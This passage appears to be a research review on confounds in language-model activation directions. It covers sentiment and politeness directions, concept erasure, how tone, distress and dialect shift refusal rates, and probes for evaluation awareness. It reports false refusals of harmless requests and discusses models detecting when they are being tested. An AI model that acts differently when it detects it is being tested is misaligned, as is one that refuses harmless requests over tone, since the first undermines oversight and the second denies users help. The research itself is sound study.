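To measure how much sentiment a persona direction contains, researchers need a sentiment direction to compare it with. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o describe 221 events, such as a change to a restaurant reservation, with a good and a bad outcome. It wrote each version in four tones and for four audiences, giving 3,536 texts. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between representations of the good and bad versions pointed in nearly the same direction for new events as for training events, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975.

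Individual texts were much less uniform, so a single sentiment direction summarizes many texts well but describes any one text poorly. Only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical good–bad difference lay along the shared direction, and removing that direction left 83% to 91% of the length. Du and colleagues could still identify the tone and the audience from the remainder better than chance.

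In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) found a similar direction without labelling any text as positive or negative. Radwan wrote roughly 50 passages for each of nine categories, from anger to tenderness, averaged the activations within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. Removing this direction while the model ran lowered accuracy at classifying film reviews by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B and 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average.

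Formality appears to be more spread out. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) compared slang and literal uses of the same word, such as "sick" for an impressive car and for feeling unwell, so that vocabulary alone could not distinguish them. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, on the model Gemma-2-9B. No single feature captured slang, but nine or ten at each of two layers responded to it in English, Hebrew and Russian alike. Steering with these shared features changed the formality of the output even in six languages that were not used to find them.

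None of these studies compared its directions with a user-persona direction, though this would be easy to do. The squared cosine between the two directions is the share of the persona direction's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.5 with sentiment would mean 25%. Even small cosines can matter, because random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02. The shared slang features had an average cosine of 0.152 with each other at the deeper layer, which was 7.8 times their average absolute cosine with random features.

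### Projecting out a surface feature

Researchers can also subtract the part of a persona direction that lies along a surface feature. If **d** is the persona direction and **v** is the direction for the surface feature, scaled to length 1, then

cleaned direction = **d** − (**d**·**v**)**v**

The invented trust direction in the opening section came from prompts that were more often polite for trusted users. Its coordinates along the persona vector and the politeness vector are (1, 2.1), and the politeness vector **v** is (0, 1). The dot product is 2.1, and subtracting 2.1 × (0, 1) leaves (1, 0), which is the persona vector alone. The same formula can remove other unwanted parts, such as the compliance in a trust direction.

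In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used the formula to clean a sentiment direction. They took the difference in means between passages about states such as serenity and passages about states such as dread, then projected out the ten directions along which 96 neutral passages varied most. Such cleaning can also remove something useful. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026), a similar step brought emotion directions closer to sentiment but did not consistently make them better at predicting it.

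Projecting out a surface feature's direction can mislead, because it can leave some of the feature behind. After Radwan removed the sentiment direction, Llama-3-8B still classified 82% of reviews correctly, down from 88%. Khan and colleagues removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models. On tweets, this lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than random removals that changed the activations by a similar amount. On film reviews, the extra drop was below 0.7 points and not statistically significant. Yet scores along the same eight directions alone had predicted the sentiment of tweets with about 90% accuracy. A persona direction with its sentiment part removed may therefore still respond to sentiment.

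Projecting out politeness can also remove part of the persona. Suppose the persona vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the politeness direction, perhaps because the model represents trust partly as warmth. Projecting out politeness then leaves a vector of length 0.8, which removes 36% of the persona vector's squared length.

Trust and emotion plausibly overlap. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) studied 1,400 personal accounts of purchases that readers had rated for trustworthiness. Probes in three models predicted the rating with 62% to 67% accuracy, and probes for the writer's joy also did well. Yeo and colleagues describe emotion as one signal readers use to judge sincerity. The study doesn't compare the trust and joy directions, so it doesn't show how much of the trust direction would be removed by projecting out joy.

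### Linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure offers a stronger guarantee than removing one chosen direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a label exactly when every class has the same average activation. The method, whose name is short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction, removes whatever correlates with the label, and reverses the rescaling. In symbols,

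erased **x** = **x** − W⁺PW(**x** − average)

where W does the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it and P picks out the part that correlates with the label.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to fit the eraser. In one test from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier identified a protected attribute with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it (chance was 50%). Later computation in the model can also restore what LEACE removed. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), erasure at one layer made a measure of an object's spatial extent linearly unreadable, but the measure was almost fully readable again after the next attention step. This recovery matters more for steering than for scoring messages at a single layer.

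*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes using LEACE to remove the source or language of documents, which helped most when that feature lay along one of the dominant directions. Politeness might well lie along one too. But erasure can't separate two labels that always occur together. If every trusted user is polite and every suspicious user is blunt, equalising the averages for polite and blunt messages also equalises those for trusted and suspicious users, so the persona direction becomes zero.

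Trust and politeness are partially confounded in the invented trust example, where 90% of the trusted prompts and 20% of the suspicious ones are polite. The average polite message therefore differs from the average blunt one in trust as well as politeness. With equally large sets, the difference is (0.71, 3) rather than (0, 3). The table shows the results of projecting out this overall difference, and of projecting out the difference between polite and blunt messages from the same kind of user.

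| Message | Original score | Overall difference removed | Same-user difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, trusted user | 3.14 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Polite, suspicious user | 2.71 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Blunt, trusted user | 0.43 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Blunt, suspicious user | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the overall difference between polite and blunt messages makes them score the same on average, and trusted users now score higher than suspicious ones. But within each kind of user, politeness now lowers the score by 0.69, whereas before the removal it raised the score. A check that compared only the overall averages would miss this reversal.

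*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that whenever two labels are associated, erasing one of them overall either destroys the linear signal for the other or leaves the erased label readable within groups that share the other label. This limit also applies to the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), which erases one concept while preserving the correlation with a wanted label. The method keeps the persona signal, but politeness remains readable among users of the same kind.

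He and colleagues instead propose equalising the averages within each group, as in the last column of the table. They tested this method on image models. In one test, on chest X-rays, the aim was to hide whether the patient had a chest tube while preserving the signs of a collapsed lung. The method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, with a similar amount of leakage about the tube. Applying it to personas would require both polite and blunt messages from each kind of user, and researchers who have enough of those can match the prompts in the first place.

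### When emotion is part of the persona

Whether sentiment should be removed depends on what the persona is meant to include. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, divides user personas into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with its own subcategories. It reports that these personas occupy coherent low-dimensional subspaces (planes, or their equivalents in a few more dimensions) rather than a single user direction. Positions within these subspaces predicted whether the model would refuse individual prompts, and interventions along them changed the user profile the model inferred.

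Under this definition, the model should represent a user's anger, and projecting out sentiment could remove that information. But the sentiment of the text can differ from the user's emotion, as when a calm user asks for help with a condolence letter or an angry user writes politely. An emotion direction built from prompts on gloomy and cheerful topics would therefore be confounded by the sentiment of the text. For a direction meant to measure intent or knowledge, the user's emotion is a possible confound, because the suspicious users in the training prompts may also be the angry ones.

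## Whether tone and emotion change refusals by themselves

If a persona direction changes refusals because it encodes tone, tone alone should change refusals. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model, by rewriting a request in another tone and counting how often the model refuses. Both emotion and politeness have changed refusal rates in such tests, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

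### Calm and distressed users

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, took 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks and put a sentence about the user's feelings in front of each, without changing the request's wording. The sentence was either calm ("My stomach feels at ease while I describe this") or distressed ("My stomach feels knotted with anxiety while I describe this"). A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale and found both versions similarly natural. In a sample of 64 complete pairs, the added sentence never changed what the user was asking for.

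The first measure of refusal uses the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Miao and colleagues chose one set of tokens to represent refusal and an equally large set to represent compliance, and calculated

refusal margin = log(total probability of refusal tokens) − log(total probability of compliance tokens)

The second measure is the share of complete replies that refuse.

| Model | Rise in refusal margin with distress | Harmless requests refused, calm | Harmless requests refused, distressed |
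|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 17.19% | 21.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.23 | 6.25% | 22.91% |

The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of refusal to compliance probability, so a rise of 0.73 roughly doubles that ratio and a rise of 3.23 multiplies it by about 25. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift, but the two models complied with only 0% and 1.56% of them with calm preambles, so refusals had almost no room to rise.

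The effect on complete replies is clearer for Qwen than for Llama. The test half of the data contained 128 harmless requests, so Llama's four-point rise is only about five extra refusals. Qwen's figure depends on what counts as a refusal. When Miao and colleagues sorted its replies to distressed users into four categories, only 18 of 128 (14%) lacked a substantive answer, fewer than the refusal rate implies. The comparison is also with a calm preamble rather than no preamble, so part of the difference could come from calm sentences making refusal less likely.

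Even so, the results suggest that a persona direction containing some distress could raise refusals for that reason alone.

The experiment can't separate the effect of negative wording from the effect of the user being distressed, because the preambles state the user's feelings outright. In one case, a user asked how to construct a fictional narrative that resembles a deception. Llama answered the calm version but declined the distressed one and suggested a mental health professional. That looks like a response to the user's state, but it could also be a learned response to words like "distressed", whoever they describe. Testing preambles about a friend's anxiety would help to distinguish these explanations.

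### Polite and rude requests

Most experiments on politeness measure accuracy rather than refusals. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), ChatGPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no difference for GPT-4o on 570 questions, with 88.7% accuracy for polite prompts and 89.0% for rude ones. We can infer little about refusals from these results, because accuracy can change even if the model answers every question.

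Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*. They asked four older OpenAI models for social media posts containing false claims, mostly about health, and changed only the line that made the request. The table gives the share of requests each model fulfilled. The models refused the rest or replied with accurate information. For the newer two of the four models, Vinay and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that sets the model's role.

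| Model and role | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, "AI assistant" | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, "helpful assistant" | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "AI assistant" | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "helpful assistant" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 66-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo is much larger than anything in the distress experiment. But it shrank to 2 points under a slightly different system prompt, and GPT-4's 6-point gap was not statistically significant. The effect of politeness on refusal is therefore not fixed, and researchers would have to measure it in the same model and with the same system prompt before subtracting it from a persona result.

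It is also doubtful that politeness alone caused the gap. Vinay and colleagues used one wording per tone, and the impolite one, which began "I do not have time to waste, just give me", also expressed haste and dropped the neutral version's phrase "an example of". GPT-3.5-turbo itself wrote the polite and impolite lines when asked for a polite one likely to be fulfilled and an impolite one unlikely to be. The lines may therefore differ in other ways that the model associated with refusal. A better test would use many independently written wordings for each tone, as Miao and colleagues did for distress.

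### Casual wording and dialect

Evidence on formality is weaker because the experiments that measure refusal mix casual wording with dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user stated their identity in standard English, and only one word varied ("Black", "White" or "Singaporean"). In others, the user gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English without stating an identity.

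Qwen never refused. Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. Tone can't explain this gap, because the rest of the sentence was identical. Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect brings refusals close to zero, but their counts only partly support this. Gemma failed to complete the sentence, without refusing outright, 630 times for the stated Black user, 116 times for African American English, and 95 times for standard English with no stated identity. So most of the drop came from leaving out the self-description. Only Singaporean English, with 16 such failures, had fewer than standard English.

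Only 38 of these 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The prompts were unfinished sentences, so Gemma may often have evaded because the task was unclear rather than out of caution. Any wording that makes the task harder to recognise could therefore raise a refusal rate that counts evasions.

Dialect has also affected a much newer model. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of 50 harmless items in the dialect and none in standard Arabic, while 26 other systems refused none in either. Each refusal was an official notice about cyber content, with no text from the model. A separate filter may have produced these refusals, in which case no direction in the model's activations could explain them.

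### How wording compares with persona, task and model

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, compared possible causes of false refusals (refusals of harmless requests). They gave 16 open-weight models three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. The prompts combined 15 personas with nine wordings. A logistic regression estimated how much each of these choices changed the odds of refusal. The table compares the highest and lowest coefficients within each factor.

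| Factor | Gap between coefficients | Odds of refusal multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 9.32 | about 11,000 |
| Task | 4.16 | 64 |
| Persona | 2.74 | 15 |
| Wording | 1.97 | 7 |

(The first row leaves out two Qwen2.5 models that almost never refused, because their coefficients are not statistically significant.)

A second measure, based on how much the refusal rate shifts when each factor is known, put the factors in the same order. *PowerBench* (2026) also found that refusal depends heavily on the model. It ranked 24 models by refusal rate on each of several types of request, and the rankings for different types correlated at 0.61 to 0.88.

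This study doesn't show whether tone matters less than who the user is, because it varied neither. Its nine wordings combined three phrasings with three answer formats, such as "Only answer with the label", and none was ruder, warmer or more formal than another. "Politeness" here refers to the texts being rated, not to the request. The persona is someone whose answer the model has to predict, not the user. For example, the prompts ask how a Black person would label a text, and a model may decline because this requires guessing a group's opinion.

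The result does show that small changes in wording can matter. "Given a text, would a … classify it as" and "A … would label this text as" have the same tone and allow the same free answers, yet their coefficients differ by 1.64, a fivefold difference in odds. Wording can have a larger effect when it changes the kind of help requested. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), models never refused requests for a list of doctors or nursing homes, but they refused 64% to 84% of questions framed as advice or trust. If trusted users in a persona dataset ask for information and suspicious ones ask for advice, matching their politeness would not remove this difference.

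### Descriptions of the user and single words

In *Who's Asking? Evaluating LLM Robustness to Inquiry Personas in Factual Question Answering*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a short first-person description of the user before factual questions whose answers don't depend on who asks, and mainly measured accuracy. (The paper is unrelated to the similarly titled study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues.) With a randomly chosen, unrelated persona, Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy on the trivia dataset TriviaQA fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, but Claude Sonnet 3.5's barely changed (92.8% to 92.3%). With a persona that suited the question, Sonnet 3 scored 85.5%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

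The persona descriptions were only loosely matched. Akpinar and colleagues took the unrelated personas from a public collection and had the tested models write the others. They told the models to imitate the length and specificity of the personas in that collection and to vary personal traits rather than linguistic features, but they report no measurements of length or tone. In their examples, the beginning reader is "a young student who likes learning about famous doctors", and the advanced reader is preparing "a retrospective analysis of seminal contributions". The vocabulary and formality of these descriptions vary with the persona, as they would in ordinary writing.

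One analysis covered 2,000 cases in which adding an unrelated persona had changed whether the answer was correct. In 206 of these, the model refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user, and in 65 it refused on ethical grounds because of the user's apparent traits. In one case, a user described as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, and the model declined to help with safecracking.

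The safecracker's tone isn't suspicious, so this refusal must depend on the content of the description, though not necessarily on an inference about the user. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports that adding one irrelevant harm-related word to the end of a prompt raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points across eight models. In a separate chat, Qwen3.5-4B could usually identify the word that didn't belong, but it still refused more often when the prompt included it. On harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, replacing one influential word with a harmless synonym lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2.

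Vocabulary may be a more serious confound than politeness. Descriptions of suspicious users tend to mention crimes, weapons or deception, so a direction built from these descriptions could affect refusal through those words even if every message were equally polite.

### Two routes from tone to refusal

An effect of tone on refusal makes the confound a live explanation, but tone may instead be acting as a cue, through what the model infers about the user. Refusal rates can't separate the two routes. As in the opening section, let s stand for the other evidence of trust, t for politeness and c for the trust inferred from politeness:

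inferred trust = s + c·t

tendency to refuse = a·(inferred trust) + b·t

Here a is the effect of trust in the user on refusal, c is the effect of politeness on that trust, and b is the direct effect of politeness on refusal. Making a message polite changes the tendency to refuse by a·c + b, and an experiment that varies only politeness measures only this sum. A change of −1 could come entirely through trust in the user (a = −2, c = 0.5, b = 0) or entirely from the direct effect (a = −2, c = 0, b = −1).

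A null result doesn't rule out an effect of tone, because a·c and b in the same formula could cancel. This could happen if politeness made a user seem more trustworthy but polite prompts also resembled ones the model had learned to refuse. An effect can also be missed when the refusal rate is already near 0% or 100%, as it was for GPT-4 and for the harmful requests in the distress experiment. And steering can push activations further along a politeness direction than any real message does, so it could have a large effect on refusals even if politeness has only a small one in conversation.

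Laubrock found that a model's answers need not match what probes read from its activations, so asking the model what it thinks of the user in each tone may not give a good estimate of c. Stating the user's identity in every prompt is more promising. If that statement fully determined what the model thinks of the user, c would be zero and any remaining effect of tone would be b.

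## Experiments that vary wording and meaning independently

Researchers can vary the wording of a message and the trait behind it separately to see which one a direction encodes. The clearest experiments of this kind are about whether a prompt is a test of the model, or what people want when they share something they made, rather than about user personas. But they use the same linear probes and differences in means as research on personas.

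### Test questions and everyday requests

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently. Researchers often look for this ability, known as evaluation awareness, by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. But the two also differ in format, because many benchmark questions have lettered answer options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, therefore varied the purpose and format of prompts independently, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

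| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening turns from MuTual | ShareGPT messages |

MMLU is a benchmark of general knowledge, ARC of school science, GSM8K of arithmetic, and MuTual of reasoning about dialogue. ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. The language model DeepSeek-V3 selected the ShareGPT messages that suited a benchmark and rewrote them, for instance as four-option questions, without mentioning a test.

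Length could also have distinguished the benchmark questions from the ShareGPT messages, since their medians were 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. This histogram matching aligns the whole distribution of lengths, whereas matching only the averages could leave one set with more very long prompts. It covered only these two cells, and the reformatted messages were slightly longer and the MuTual turns shorter.

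An ordinary probe was trained on the benchmark questions and the casual ShareGPT messages, the usual contrast in earlier work. A crossed probe was trained on all four cells. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24. Results at the other layers were similar.

| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
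| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary probe is almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but its accuracy across all four cells, weighted equally, is 51%, about the same as guessing. The invented trust direction in the opening section failed in the same way.

Formality had almost no effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the casual ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone but kept their structure, the ordinary probe still classified about 0% of them as tests. That result alone could hide a shift too small to cross the probe's cut-off, but making the benchmark-format messages formal didn't raise their rate either, which was 88% to 91%. Matching these prompts for formality would have left the surface feature that did matter uncontrolled, so researchers have to measure which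 feature matters for each direction.

When rewriting messages, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in the answers to its multiple-choice questions. With these answers present, the ordinary probe classified only 55% to 70% of the reformatted messages as tests. The rate rose to about 94% after Devbunova removed the answers. A by-product of rewriting can therefore hide a confound as well as create one.

A probe that responds only to test-like formatting will miss a test in a casual format, and its accuracy on benchmark questions won't reveal this. The ordinary probe may still have relied on a reasonable cue, since four lettered options are good evidence of a test and the model has no information that the question started out as a real request.

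### Did the crossed probe learn the sources?

The crossed probe's success is harder to interpret because both real-use cells come from ShareGPT and both test cells come from other datasets. A probe could classify all four correctly from ShareGPT's topics and typical requests. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't rule this out, because they come from the same datasets. The probe might also detect DeepSeek-V3's style, which appears only in the reformatted real-use messages.

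The MuTual cell makes this explanation plausible. The crossed probe classified every MuTual prompt as a test, although each prompt is only the opening turn of a dialogue, cut off from the rest of the exercise, and does little to suggest a test. The probe could have done this just by recognising scripted dialogue. Because the prompts do so little to suggest a test, the ordinary probe's 0% on them may not be a mistake. Devbunova describes the MuTual cell as an approximation. The 94.5% is the firmer finding, because that comparison uses requests from the same source and changes only their format.

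In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three different datasets, so the labels for reasoning type and dataset were identical. Probes for both were 100% accurate on Qwen3-14B. After the researchers removed everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response could linearly predict, accuracy fell to 33.5%, or chance. This does not establish their conclusion that the probe had detected only format, because removing the dataset label also removes the reasoning label. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the types of reasoning perfectly.

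In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same task but different framings, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", so the direction can't have learned to tell data sources apart. At its best layer, it separated an unseen honesty benchmark from real conversations with a score above 0.7 in all six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although it scored below chance at several layers. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two test sets still differ in topic, style and length. A direction that had learned only tone from the 16 pairs could use those differences to separate the test sets, so the score doesn't show that the direction encodes who the model is talking to.

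### Intent behind an identical message

The main evidence of meaning beyond wording comes from *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026). Someone who shares something they made may want it recognised as an achievement or evaluated critically. Kwon wrote pairs of messages that differ only in their openings and share an ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one opening, the user is proud of the birdhouse and doesn't usually share what they make. In the other, the user asks the model to be blunt about its flaws. The messages covered 60 objects, with eight phrasings of each intent. Kwon read the activation after the shared ending, just before the reply.

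Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth, leaving out each pair in turn, so memorising words like "proud" and "blunt" would not help. A word-count classifier scored at most 0.48 on the phrasings left out, no better than guessing. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. The probe reached 1.00 in all six models tested, which came from four families.

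The rise in the probe's score with depth is better evidence here than in the dashboard study, because Kwon checked how early the wording reaches the last token. When the probe could rely on familiar words, it scored 1.00 at layer 6, so its improvement on new phrasings in later layers must come from further processing.

Word counts are an easy baseline to beat, though, since they treat "proud" and "pleased" as unrelated. A probe that grouped phrasings by general theme would also pass this test. The 120 messages contain only eight pairs of phrasings, so the perfect score is based on fewer than 120 independent cases. The people who want recognition also sound warmer than those who want criticism, the same confound as in the trust example.

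Kwon's other contrasts address some of these doubts.

| What the sender wants | How the message conveys it | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation | Stated | 0.46–0.48 | 1.00 |
| Recognition or evaluation | Explicit request in both versions | 0.69 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Recognition or evaluation | Implied by context | 0.65 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Emotional support or practical help | Implied by context | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 |
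| To vent or to get a solution | Stated | 0.79 | 0.97–1.00 |

The second row rules out a probe that only detects whether the user gave an instruction. In the third row, the user implies the preference without naming it, by saying that the object is "a birthday present for my mom" or that it is "going in my portfolio". The last row shows that no choice of phrasing can fully separate some meanings from their wording, because people can hardly ask to vent without using the vocabulary of venting.

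Kwon also varied warmth independently of implied intent by writing warm and neutral messages for each intent. Among equally warm messages, the probe identified the intent perfectly. A probe trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones scored 0.83 for Qwen2.5-3B and only 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on neutral messages and tested on warm ones scored 0.75 to 0.80. The probes could therefore still detect intent when the tone changed, but only weakly in Llama. They scored lower across tones even though the intent direction was nearly at right angles to the warmth direction, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.16. A low cosine with a surface feature evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working when that feature changes.

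The probe was not simply detecting which reply the model was about to give. Qwen2.5-3B offered unsolicited feedback to 35% of the people who wanted recognition, although the probe classified their intent correctly. Kwon also built a direction from the replies alone, contrasting those that gave feedback with those that only acknowledged the object. Its cosine similarity with the intent direction was 0.09 to 0.13 in three models, not far above the 0.01 to 0.09 for random directions.

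### Two framings of one concept

Kwon asked whether a probe still works on new phrasings. Noël instead tested whether new phrasings would have produced the same direction, and found that they often would not. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.3749, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same framings and different tasks (see the opening section).

The lower figure includes pairs of directions that share a framing, because Noël combined each of six test framings with each of six real-use framings, giving 36 combinations. Of the variance, 27.3% was common to all the directions, 39.9% depended on the test framing and 31.5% depended on the real-use framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.67 for directions with the same test framing, 0.59 for those with the same real-use framing, and 0.27 for those that share neither. Weighting these cosines by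 the number of pairs of each type gives an average of 0.375, which agrees with the measured average.

However, the framings differ in meaning as well as wording. One real-use framing describes a private everyday chat and another describes an agent halfway through a job, so the directions may differ partly because the situations do. The common 27.3% could also include vocabulary that all the test framings share, so it does not necessarily represent the idea of being tested.

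Noël then examined the claim, based on such directions, that larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had reported that a probe's score rises with model size, and Manek (2026) had reported that it falls. Each study used one set of contrasting prompts. The score measures how well a direction separates test-like prompts from real ones at the best layer. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 0.5 is perfect. In the table, the test framing is always a trial monitored by an oversight team, and only the real-use framing changes. The models are four versions of Qwen2.5, with sizes given in billions of parameters.

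| Real-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15, and both published values lie within the range of these correlations. A researcher could therefore have reached either conclusion without doing anything unusual.

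Correlations over four models are fragile, and random slopes would also often produce both signs. To check, Noël recomputed the slopes on separate halves of the scoring prompts. They correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a correction for the smaller halves, so the slopes mostly reflect the framings rather than noise from the choice of scoring prompts. Both signs also appeared with Qwen3 and OLMo-2, although 67% and 83% of the combinations, respectively, were positive. The choice of framing therefore doesn't make the sign arbitrary in every family, but a single choice can still produce the less common sign.

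More prompts of the same kind wouldn't have solved this. In Qwen2.5, differences between models explained 0.8% of the variance in scores (3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2). Much more came from different models scoring higher under different framings. Noël estimates that the reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would reach 0.021 with one framing and unlimited scoring prompts, and 0.541 with unlimited framings and the existing number of prompts.

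The scoring prompts also had a format confound. The test-like prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the others were real requests. A word-count classifier separated the two groups with a score of 0.993 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Noël also rebuilt the direction from Manek's released prompts after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, which removes the direction's meaning. These rebuilt directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

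### Where the designs agree and clash

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devbunova | Length, in two of the four cells | Purpose and format | Source dataset, topic, the rewriting model's style |
| Kwon | The end of the message and the object | Intent and phrasing, and warmth in one experiment | Tone of the stated intents |
| Noël | Task text | Framing of the test and of real use | Tone and vocabulary of the framings, and the situations they describe |

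Kwon and Noël avoid Devbunova's source problem because the same object or task appears on both sides of the contrast. Their weakness is that the meaning comes from a short added text that one researcher wrote, and any feature of that text can vary with the label. All three experiments still indicate that a high score on prompts written like the training prompts can't show what a direction represents.

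Kwon's probe worked perfectly on new phrasings, whereas Noël's directions changed greatly with the framing. Both results can be true because two quite different directions can sort the same prompts correctly. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) show this in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts and took differences in means. Vectors built from eight stories per side separated new stories well, with median scores of 0.81 to 0.93 on the 0.5-to-1 scale, yet two such vectors for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47.

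Kwon's probe was also trained on seven pairs of phrasings together, while each of Noël's directions came from one pair. If the parts specific to each phrasing are unrelated, averaging directions from several pairs shrinks those parts. With Noël's figures, the part shared across pairs would grow from 27% of the squared length for one pair to about 72% for the average of seven independent pairs, since 27.3 / (27.3 + 72.7/7) = 0.72. The comparison is rough because Kwon trained a classifier and did not average directions.

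Results from Scherbakov and colleagues' stories support the same conclusion. With 128 stories per side, the cosine between two independent vectors rose to 0.91 or more. The full set had 1,000 stories per side, written by two models in five languages and ten genres. When one language was left out, the vector built from the remaining stories had a median cosine of about 0.95 with the vector built from that language alone. The median was 0.92 when a genre was left out and 0.87 when one model's stories were left out. So the choice of model that wrote the stories affected the direction more than the choice of language did.

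Using more stories makes a direction stable but doesn't remove a confound. Vocabulary clearly had some influence, because vectors stabilised faster when the two sides of a contrast differed more in their wording. Egoism versus altruism, loyalty versus betrayal, and truthfulness versus lying were among the slowest 5% of pairs to stabilise in all three models tested. These pairs are close to the traits researchers use as user personas, so small persona datasets may give especially unstable directions.

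Some changes to a prompt affect the vectors less. Scherbakov and colleagues placed the same stories in five different prompt templates, and the resulting vectors had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This is compatible with Noël's result, because the template was the same on both sides of the contrast and largely cancelled, whereas Noël contrasted the framings themselves. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for true and false statements were very similar when trained with differently worded instructions, but these probes mostly had low cosines with probes trained without any instruction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors from different types of prompt had cosines as low as 0.07 but tended to steer well on the same datasets, so vectors with low cosines may still share the part that affects behaviour.

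### What carries over to user personas

The danger applies equally to Fuentes and Mueller's expertise direction, because it comes from how researchers compute a direction, whatever the concept. Any vocabulary or tone that separates their expert sentences from their novice ones becomes part of the direction, just as the framings became part of Noël's directions.

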